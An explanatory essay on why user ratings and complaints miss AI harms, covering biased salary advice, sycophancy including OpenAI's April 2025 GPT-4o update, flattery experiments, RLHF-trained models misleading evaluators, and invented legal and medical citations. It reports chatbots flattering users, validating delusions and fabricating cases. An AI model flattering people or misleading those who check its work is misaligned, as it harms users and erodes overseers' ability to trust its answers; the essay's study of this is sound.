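Even that would rarely settle the matter, because the models' answers vary from one query to the next. Born and colleagues express the gap as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of the answers. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 across the models. If the answers for each gender follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that a randomly chosen man's figure is higher than a randomly chosen woman's is

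P(man's figure is higher) = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to 54% for the smallest d and 65% for the largest, compared with 50% if the models treated everyone alike. A suspicious user who asked the question twice, once under a man's name, would get the higher figure for the woman between 35% and 46% of the time. She might reasonably conclude that she had been imagining things.

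An 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level requires about 15.7/d² answers per group. That is about 50 for women and 50 for men with the largest d, and about 800 for each with the smallest. Someone asking for advice on a job offer gets far fewer answers than this, so they can't reliably detect the gap themselves.

Users may not know that they have revealed anything about themselves. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that models' answers varied with signs of race, gender and age in users' writing, on subjects including medicine, law, government benefits and salaries. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) also found differences in the salary advice that models gave to different personas, with at least one statistically significant difference in more than half of the combinations of field, seniority and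 persona type.

Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed nothing about her own preferences is discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They are responding to the possible defence that the models are predicting what women and men tend to want. That defence also fits parental leave better than a lower salary target for the same job. A more serious limitation is that the study covered the advice but not its effects. Born and colleagues do not know how many people follow the advice. Real users also often tell a chatbot more about themselves than these prompts included, which could narrow or widen the gap.

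### What users can find together

People who cannot see a pattern individually may still find it by comparing their experiences. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied how users do this without a researcher or company organising them. They define everyday algorithm auditing as the ways people detect, understand and investigate a system's harmful behaviour through ordinary use. Typically, someone notices something odd and tells others, who propose explanations and test them. In successful cases, the company then fixes the problem.

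A well-known case began with a video call in which the software failed to recognise a Black man's face and erased him from the picture. His colleague Madland, who is white, posted an image of the two of them on Twitter to show what had happened, and Twitter's software automatically cropped the preview so that only Madland was visible. He posted that as well. Other users then uploaded their own pictures to see whom the software would crop out, and they argued over whether the results showed a racial pattern. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but its users found a problem that those tests had missed.

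Professional testers miss such harms even when they try hard. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent many months removing gender and racial biases from image-captioning software. After its release, users complained about problems the team had never considered, such as captions that called mosques and synagogues "churches". *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) suggests that some behaviour arises only in particular settings, or looks harmful only to people who know those settings, and that testers may not think of those settings in advance.

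Comparison also helps people who are already looking for problems. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a tool that let users check image generators for bias by viewing the results of two prompts side by side. Participants often found harms this way that they had previously overlooked, and 74% of the 164 reports they submitted compared the results of different prompts. The tool encouraged such comparisons, so the percentage does not measure how often people would make them on their own.

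The problem in the Twitter case was unusually easy for users to notice and check. A single picture contained both the man the software had kept and the man it had removed, so one person could see the unequal treatment. The crop was public, and anyone who doubted the pattern could upload another picture and show everybody the result. Salary advice, by contrast, is given to one person at a time in private chats and varies at random. If a group of friends compared their answers, differences in their occupations and experience could easily hide a gap of a few thousand dollars. To find it, they would have to agree on one fictional candidate, change only the name and collect up to 1,600 answers. A determined group could do that, but they would be running an experiment like the one by Born and colleagues, and someone would have to suspect the problem before they started.

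Personalisation makes harm harder to recognise, because when a chatbot adapts to each user, two people may get different answers for reasons neither can reconstruct. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that emerge from the way a person interacts with such a tool. It adds that even audits by users often aim to produce technical recommendations for developers, which do not help the affected person while the harm is occurring.

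Users acting together are also unlikely to find the other harms. Comparing this week's answers with a friend's will not reveal a dependence that has grown over a year, and the absent husband has no answers to compare. Comparison can also strengthen false beliefs. In one group of severe cases in *Who's in Charge?*, Claude had agreed with users who believed they were cosmic warriors or divine incarnations, and these users often cited other AI systems' answers as further evidence.

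## Flattery and agreement that people like

Users don't complain about some easily visible problems because they enjoy them. The main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her plan to leave her job and open a candle shop, and it calls the plan brilliant. She may notice that the praise is excessive but still click thumbs-up because she enjoyed reading it.

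A problem she had failed to notice would have left her rating about where it was. Flattery she enjoys raises the rating, so the feedback counts in the model's favour. If users rate flattering and ordinary conversations equally often, then

share of thumbs-up = b + p(a − b)

where p is the prevalence of flattery, a is the share of thumbs-up among rated conversations with flattery, and b is the share among the others. With a at 85% and b at 75%, a model that flatters in one conversation in ten gets 76% thumbs-up, and a model that flatters in half of them gets 80%. A developer comparing the two would choose the second. Claude conversations that gave users false beliefs also earned above-average ratings, but those users did not know that anything was wrong.

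### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The company's main account of the episode is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Training was part of the cause. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

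The update then passed most of OpenAI's checks. It did well on the standard test sets, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who try out each model by hand, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the users' approval and decided to launch the update.

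The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

User approval was one of the signals used to train the model and then to decide whether it was ready. A test that relies on the same preference as the training is poorly suited to detecting that the training gave that preference too much weight.

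*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them unnamed. It reports that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. It also reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate people. Three employees said the team set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but they leave different impressions of how much the company knew.

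The favourable test and the later outcry are compatible. Suppose 1% of users strongly dislike the new version and never give it a thumbs-up, while approval among the other 99% rises from 75% to 80%. Average approval still rises to about 79%. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so 1% would be five million people.

### Why this case drew complaints

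OpenAI says two days of monitoring, including user feedback, made the problem clear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the "most vocal users" complained right away that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Neither account explains why these users objected to something the test users had liked, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

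Exaggeration is the most likely explanation. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, asked about 1,000 people to judge written replies to descriptions of conflicts, with five levels of reply from critical to gushing. Participants trusted neutral or mildly supportive replies more than critical ones and saw them as more competent, but both ratings fell once the replies became flattering. The April update may have made replies that flattering in many conversations. However, the participants were judging replies to prepared scenarios, and flattery is probably easier to see through when it is not about your own life.

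The change was also sudden, so regular users could compare ChatGPT's answers with those of the week before. A screenshot of ChatGPT praising a soggy cereal cafe is funny without any context. That may have helped the complaints spread, but neither account measures how widely people shared such screenshots.

The reception of the previous version fits the idea that people mainly report flattery when it becomes absurd. OpenAI went back to this version, which dated from late March and had been the default for about a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote afterwards that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version was one of them. Neither account describes a similar outcry against it. OpenAI kept the March version to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

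An earlier warning had come in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The company's strategy chief said these messages first alerted the company to the new behaviour. Because they were praise, a count of complaints would not have included them. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

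Even people who discuss sycophancy in public do not all object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of the subject and found serious concern in about 9% of them and a loss of trust in about another 1%. Some users defended ChatGPT's agreement as a legitimate therapeutic technique.

### What flattering advice does, and how people rate it

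The best-known experiments are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed a user's past or planned actions 49% more often. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or disapprove of their actions.

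After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering version were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people were 43% to 62% more convinced and 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

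Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They generally reported 6% to 9% more trust in the flattering model and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". These people liked the agreement without recognising it as flattery, so users can fail to notice a problem that they like.

The design has two weaknesses. First, the comparison chatbot disapproved of the user, so the gap in ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. Second, nobody knew who had been at fault in the disputes discussed in the live chats, so some of the participants who became more convinced they were right may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence on that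 point, because the forum's readers had already judged them.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) removed much of the first weakness by comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. People who discussed a personal situation with the flattering version felt better understood and more valued, but rated its practical advice no higher. In another experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best.

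In a separate experiment by the same team with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other party more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the criticism their comparison group received. However, the two teams measured different outcomes, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

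More flattery does not always bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and measured its behavior on standard tests. One test measured how often the model agreed with a view the user had stated, and another measured how often it was correct when a user kept disputing its answers.

| Instructions to the model | Agreed with the user's view | Correct under pressure |
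|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Flatter strongly | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Nearly 400 people then used one of these versions, or a mildly flattering one, to discuss a policy question or improve an email. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the model without instructions and the two flattering versions, but the groups had only about 50 people each, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. It also found no significant effect on how often people changed their opinions or on the quality of the finished emails. The accurate version therefore had no obvious benefit for these users.

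The results conflict on strong flattery, which reduced trust in Yu and Rau's scenarios but increased approval in the live chats of Cheng and colleagues. Across the results, contradicting people lowered approval. A developer relying on ratings would have rejected Naveed and Fain's accurate version and had no warning about the version that was wrong nine times in ten under pressure.

### Protests against a less flattering model

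OpenAI ran into this problem in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that OpenAI had presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements.

Users protested within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, calling the newer models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless" (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026). Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, and the protests continued. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026.

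The change these users complained about was partly meant to reduce a problem. A team that ranked its complaints by volume would have concluded that the new model was too cold and should be as warm as the old one. OpenAI's usage figures supported the same conclusion. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

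The protesters wanted more than flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. Many people objected mainly to losing a choice they had paid for. A business owner who had built a routine around one model's behaviour could reasonably complain about losing it without notice, however sycophantic the model was.

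The posts are also a poor guide to how many users wanted GPT-4o back. The posts Lai collected came from only 381 accounts, which averaged nearly four posts each, and people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use a hashtag calling for the old model. To look for distress, OpenAI had to examine conversations directly. In a sample analysed after GPT-5's release, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. That figure does not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, but few of those people were likely to complain that ChatGPT agreed with them.

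### Whether enjoyed agreement is a harm

Defenders of the warmer models argue that if an adult wants encouragement after a bad day, gets it and says it helped, a company that takes it away is substituting its own judgement for the user's. One protester in Lai's sample compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Some OpenAI employees had made a similar argument in a 2020 dispute over Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, saying that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted.

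A researcher who has heard only the user's side of a quarrel may mistake sympathy for sycophancy when the user really was wronged. Yu and Rau found that people trusted mildly supportive replies more than critical ones, and a supportive reply is often a good one.

Critics answer that ratings come too early and from only one of the people affected. Some users who sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it soon afterwards. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the person who might have received an apology could not rate the responses. Users' own judgements can also conflict, so respecting their judgement does not settle which one to follow. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, yet participants in their own study were least satisfied with the most accurate version.

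One compromise is to tell people about the flattery and let them decide, but a warning may do little to reduce its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some of them saw a banner with a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably make them less convinced that they were right or more willing to make amends.

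The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. Their data support a weaker claim, because the margin of error is wide enough that the warnings could have reduced people's conviction by up to 0.2 standard deviations, which is as large as the effect on trust. Even so, a warning label is not a reliable remedy, and people who have read one may not have discounted the praise.

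Critics of flattering chatbots and those who call the critics paternalistic make different predictions about what happens later, and an experiment could test them. Researchers could randomly assign people who are deciding how to handle a real quarrel to a flattering or a neutral chatbot. Months later, they could show each person the advice the other chatbot would have given and ask which they would rather have had. They could also ask the other party how the quarrel ended, without saying which chatbot was involved. If people still preferred the flattering advice and the other parties were no worse off, the charge of paternalism would be strong. Widespread regret, or worse outcomes for the other parties, would support the critics.

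The existing evidence is far from showing that. In the longest experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people talked to their assigned chatbot 12 times over three weeks. Those with the flattering version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had planned this comparison only as an exploratory one. People with the flattering version spent no less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different. None of these experiments included the other people in participants' quarrels.

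When agreement comforts a user and affects nobody else, the user's informed and lasting approval is probably the best test available, but that approval can't establish whether the user's sister deserved an apology.

### Setting ratings aside

An analyst can read the feedback correctly without settling that dispute by asking whether each behaviour under study would please the user at the time. If it would, the analyst should not treat thumbs ratings, satisfaction scores, A/B preferences or return visits as evidence that the behaviour is rare or harmless. Complaints still show that it occurs, but it could be common without drawing any.

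Measuring satisfaction over a longer period is not a safe substitute. After the April update, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. But in the three-week experiment, people kept finding the flattering chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, and felt better understood by it as the weeks passed.

Better signals do not depend on whether the user enjoyed the answer:

| Signal | How to collect it | Main weakness |
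|---|---|---|
| Backing both sides | Describe the same quarrel from each person's point of view and count how often the model clears both | Sometimes neither person is at fault |
| Giving way | Dispute a correct answer without new evidence and count how often the model abandons it | Works only where the right answer is known |
| Favouring the author | Submit the same work as the user's own and as someone else's, and compare the comments | Covers only feedback on work |
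| Expert objections | Ask experienced testers specifically about flattery before release | Relies on their judgement |
| Later outcomes | Ask users about regret weeks afterwards, and ask the other people affected where possible | Slow, and many people will not reply |

Naveed and Fain used versions of the first three from published tests. Expert objections are useful only if they can stop a launch. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking releases over such objections even when A/B results look good.

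If a survey is the only option, it should ask about the flattery itself. Yu and Rau's questionnaire, for example, asks whether the assistant would have agreed even if the user had clearly been wrong. But people who mistake agreement for objectivity will still answer no. Language models can fill in the same questionnaire for large numbers of replies. In Yu and Rau's test, the models distinguished flattering replies from restrained ones but scored them on a different scale from people, so their scores are better for comparing two versions of a model than for estimating what users think.

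Developers should also read their most enthusiastic messages as carefully as their complaints. OpenAI's executives received the emails about the mysteries of the universe in March 2025, the month before the update that users complained about.

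## Errors in fields the user does not know

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit usually can't tell whether the answer is right, because they asked without knowing enough to check it. Unlike people who enjoy flattery, they would object to a wrong answer if they knew what was wrong with it.

Economists have studied the same difficulty in purchases. Buyers can judge a chair before they pay for it and a restaurant after they have eaten there. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for things whose quality buyers can't judge even after use, at least without paying for more information. Its example is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether the appendix was diseased or healthy, and so can't tell whether the operation was necessary. Darby and Karni were interested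 in fraud, which is easier when the same garage diagnoses the fault and sells the repair. A chatbot user asking about an unfamiliar field is just as dependent on what the supplier says, even though the chatbot has no repair to sell.

Whether an answer is a credence good depends on who reads it. A tax lawyer will immediately spot a false statement about inheritance tax that her client has to take on trust. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, notes that laypeople are not trained to compare possible diagnoses or judge how reliable an answer is for their own case. This makes them easier to sway and less likely to notice bad advice.

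An error can still come to light in several ways:

| What reveals the error | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A bad result | A spreadsheet formula returns an error message | The result comes years later or has many possible causes |
| A second source | A government website gives a different deadline | The user has no reason to look, or asks the same model again |
| A specialist | An accountant says the tax deduction does not exist | The user turned to the model because specialists are expensive |
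| An opponent | The landlord's lawyer looks up a case the tenant cited | Most questions have no opponent |

A user who doesn't suspect an error and has nobody to dispute the answer with can discover the error only through a bad result. In medicine and law, results are often slow to appear and hard to interpret. A rash may clear up despite the wrong cream, and a tenant may lose in court for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's advice.

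### How often non-specialists notice

*But it sounded confident* tested this with medical advice. In the study, 115 people read chatbot advice in 15 scenarios, covering complaints such as chest pain, heartburn and a child's high fever. Ten of the answers were accurate. For each one, participants said whether they agreed that it was accurate.

When the advice about chest pain was wrong, 42% of participants disagreed that it was accurate, 27% thought it was accurate and the rest were neutral. When the advice about a rash was wrong, 58% disagreed that it was accurate. In the scenario where participants did best, nearly a quarter still failed to reject the bad advice. Detection is probably lower in ordinary use, because the researchers prompted participants to think about accuracy and chatbot users get no such prompt.

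Participants also rejected good advice. On average, about 14% disagreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and for one of the fever scenarios it was 30%. These false alarms matter because right answers usually outnumber wrong ones. If people object whenever they think an answer is wrong, then

share of objections that are justified = p d / (p d + (1 − p) m)

where p is the share of answers that are wrong, d is the share of wrong answers that people recognise, and m is the share of right answers that they mistake for wrong ones. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, people recognise half of them, and m is 14%. Out of 1,000 answers, users will object to 25 wrong ones and 133 right ones, so only about one objection in six is justified. A developer who received these objections would need a doctor to sort them.

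People who follow bad advice may also think well of it. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified samples with help from an AI system that gave biased recommendations. Those who accepted the faulty advice more freely made more errors and tended to find the system more helpful (a correlation of 0.43). This may be because trusting people both follow advice and rate it highly, but either way, the people the system misled most would be unlikely to report it. Most participants noticed that the system made some errors, including 82% of those the researchers had not warned, but this did not necessarily help them recognize when to overrule it.

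Two older studies found similar problems with programming answers. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. In a small test, 12 programmers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied the effects of training a model on human approval. The training did not make the model more accurate, but people with a few minutes to check an answer became more likely to accept a wrong one, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

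Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and some of the cruder errors have become rarer. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises a *Nature* report on an analysis that retested 20 models for 50 known quirks. The analysis, which has not yet been peer reviewed, found that nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared and that the newest models almost never cited nonexistent academic sources.

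The errors that remain can be harder for a layperson to find. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes recent tests by Harvey, a legal AI company. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, and some of the briefs relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. All the cited cases were real, and the briefs could pass for ordinary legal writing. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, but recognising a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute.

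### Invented court cases

Courts provide the best-documented example of errors that the user missed and somebody else caught. In 2023, two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the opposing lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the two lawyers produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Charlotin describes the case in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about hallucinations, which are false material that a model presents as real. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000.

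Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started a database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025. It held 99 cases a month later (Hiltzik, 2025, *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court, not just an opponent, has found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

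The database records the court, the type of party, the AI tool and the penalty, but not who found the error. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often point out the fakes and judges sometimes discover them. For example, in a mortgage dispute described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lender's lawyer discovered that six cases in the borrower's brief did not exist. The borrower's side replied with more invented cases, bringing the total to 23.

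In Louisiana, a judge found seven quotations in a lawyer's brief that did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk had already caught other fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The database can't include errors that users catch before they file, so this case would not be in it if he had checked the second draft.

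### How the count depends on who checks

Opposing lawyers often fail to check each other's citations. In a Minnesota case, *Nuvola v. Wright*, the judge found citations to non-existent cases by looking up the key decisions herself. The opposing lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the cases his opponent cited. In a New York appeal, the judges reprimanded two lawyers for failing to mention apparent fabrications in an opponent's brief. One of the lawyers explained that she had focused on a different issue.

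*Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes both cases and gives a sensible reason for the lapses. Many citations support minor points that nobody disputes, and checking them all costs the client money. Invented cases are therefore more likely to go undetected when they support a point the other side doesn't intend to contest.

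Some judges now expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that courts have admonished lawyers for not reporting fake ones. If lawyers respond by checking more, the database could grow even if the number of fake citations in filings does not.

Fakes that somebody spots may still not reach the database. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that judges probably don't mention them all. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. Of about 1,600 cases in the database in mid-2026, 1,116 came from the United States and 59 from Britain. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is especially strong because court information is more accessible there, so the difference partly reflects access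 to records.

The mix of people in the database may also be misleading. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found 111 decisions that flagged invented cases, 78% of which involved people representing themselves. Macintosh Zheng argues that a person without legal training has no reason to suspect a confident, well-formatted list of cases. Ontario now requires parties to certify that the cases they cite are authentic, but someone who doesn't know that models invent cases will sign in good faith. Macintosh Zheng is building a citation checker and Charlotin has developed one, so both have a commercial interest in the problem.

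People without lawyers probably do make more of these errors, but their errors may also be easier to catch, because a lawyer on the other side can search a commercial legal database. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) notes that people representing themselves lack access to those databases and are the least equipped to detect fakes. When a lawyer cites an invented case against someone without a lawyer, the judge may be the only person likely to notice.

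Charlotin doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He may be right, but the database can't establish it. As he told Hiltzik in 2025, "I can only cover cases where people got caught." Estimating the true number would require searching a random sample of filings, including those nobody challenged.

The number of filings that could cite invented cases is certainly large. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints by people representing themselves in two categories of US federal lawsuit. He estimated that 13.9% of recent complaints not written on standard forms showed such signs, after subtracting the share his method flagged in complaints from before generative AI. This estimate does not show how many of the complaints cite invented cases.

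The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models, but the count did not follow earlier changes in the models. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from about 25% with early models to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The number of known filings with fake citations grew throughout. Newer models, which this test did not cover, may still explain the recent decline, but the count alone is not enough to confirm this.

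### References that nobody has a reason to check

Fabricated references also get into medical journals, where no opponent checks them. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit in *The Lancet* of 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if its title was missing from all four databases they searched. They found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026, and the researchers consider language models a likely cause.

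Publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. A count of only the papers that had drawn a response, like Charlotin's count of only filings that a court has written about, would have found about 45. Some publishers may have known about a fake but been slow to act, so the number of papers in which someone had noticed a fake could be higher.

Peer reviewers are specialists, yet they missed these references. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, had a fake reference in one of his own papers after using an AI app to polish it. He told CBS News that it passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*). Specialists find few errors unless they have a reason to look. A reviewer gains nothing by checking each reference in a paper, whereas a lawyer who exposes an invented case weakens the other side.

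Most private conversations with a chatbot get even less scrutiny than a journal article. When a woman asks about her heartburn, no opposing party or editor checks the answer, and outsiders can rarely audit it later. The reporting rate for questions like hers is probably closer to the journals' rate than to the courts'.

### What specialists find and what users complain about

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

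Ordinary users object far less often, with a dislike rate of 0.16% of sessions in the Tencent logs. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the products and questions differ and a reader may not mind everything that bothers a journalist. Public broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for an audience, which gives them some reason to grade strictly. But readers are likely to miss sourcing faults, because a link under a claim looks reassuring and only someone who opens it will discover that the article doesn't support the claim.

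Users complain publicly about AI medical advice, but they do not always discover the problems themselves. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) examined online discussions and found recurring worries about inaccurate or unsafe answers. One post cited evidence that ChatGPT Health had failed to refer 52% of simulated medical emergencies for urgent care. The writer was passing on a test result and may never have received a wrong answer. An analyst who counted such posts as error reports would be counting people who had heard about specialists' findings.

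Another user complained that Google's AI was "very unhelpful" because it recommended emergency procedures after a possible exposure to a brain-eating amoeba. Infection with the amoeba is nearly always fatal, so the user may have been wrong, even if the answer was alarming. A doctor should read the conversation before a developer labels the complaint as a medical error or dismisses it.

Specialists' views of which legal errors matter also differ from what the public record suggests. Most entries in Charlotin's database concern invented or misrepresented authorities, which a court can identify by looking them up. A needless concession of the kind Harvey found will rarely lead to a judicial reprimand, because the opponent benefits from it and has no reason to complain.

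### When specialists' own reports are enough

But some users are specialists, such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, who can recognise errors in their own fields. One report from a pharmacist about a wrong maximum dose could protect thousands of people who would never have noticed it. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports on interviews with public defenders, who represent defendants who can't afford a lawyer. One defender read the cases cited by two legal publishers' AI tools and found that the tools often cited real cases for principles those cases didn't support.

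Reports like that are enough to show that a problem exists. They can also reflect laypeople's experience reasonably well if specialists and laypeople use the same model and the model gets the fact wrong however the question is phrased. For example, a lawyer and a tenant may ask about a filing deadline in almost the same words and get the same false date. The specialist also has to report the error rather than just work around it. Another public defender asked ChatGPT for a section of the Washington state code and got the wrong one, but found the answer fairly quickly by "babysitting" the model. Someone with less knowledge might have stopped at the first reply, and the defender who corrected it had little reason to file a complaint.

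The objection is much weaker when the answer depends on how a person describes the situation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models correctly identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than a control group that used any source they liked. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now old, so the gap may have narrowed. But a doctor who gave one of them a complete case description would have seen few of the failures that ordinary people encountered.

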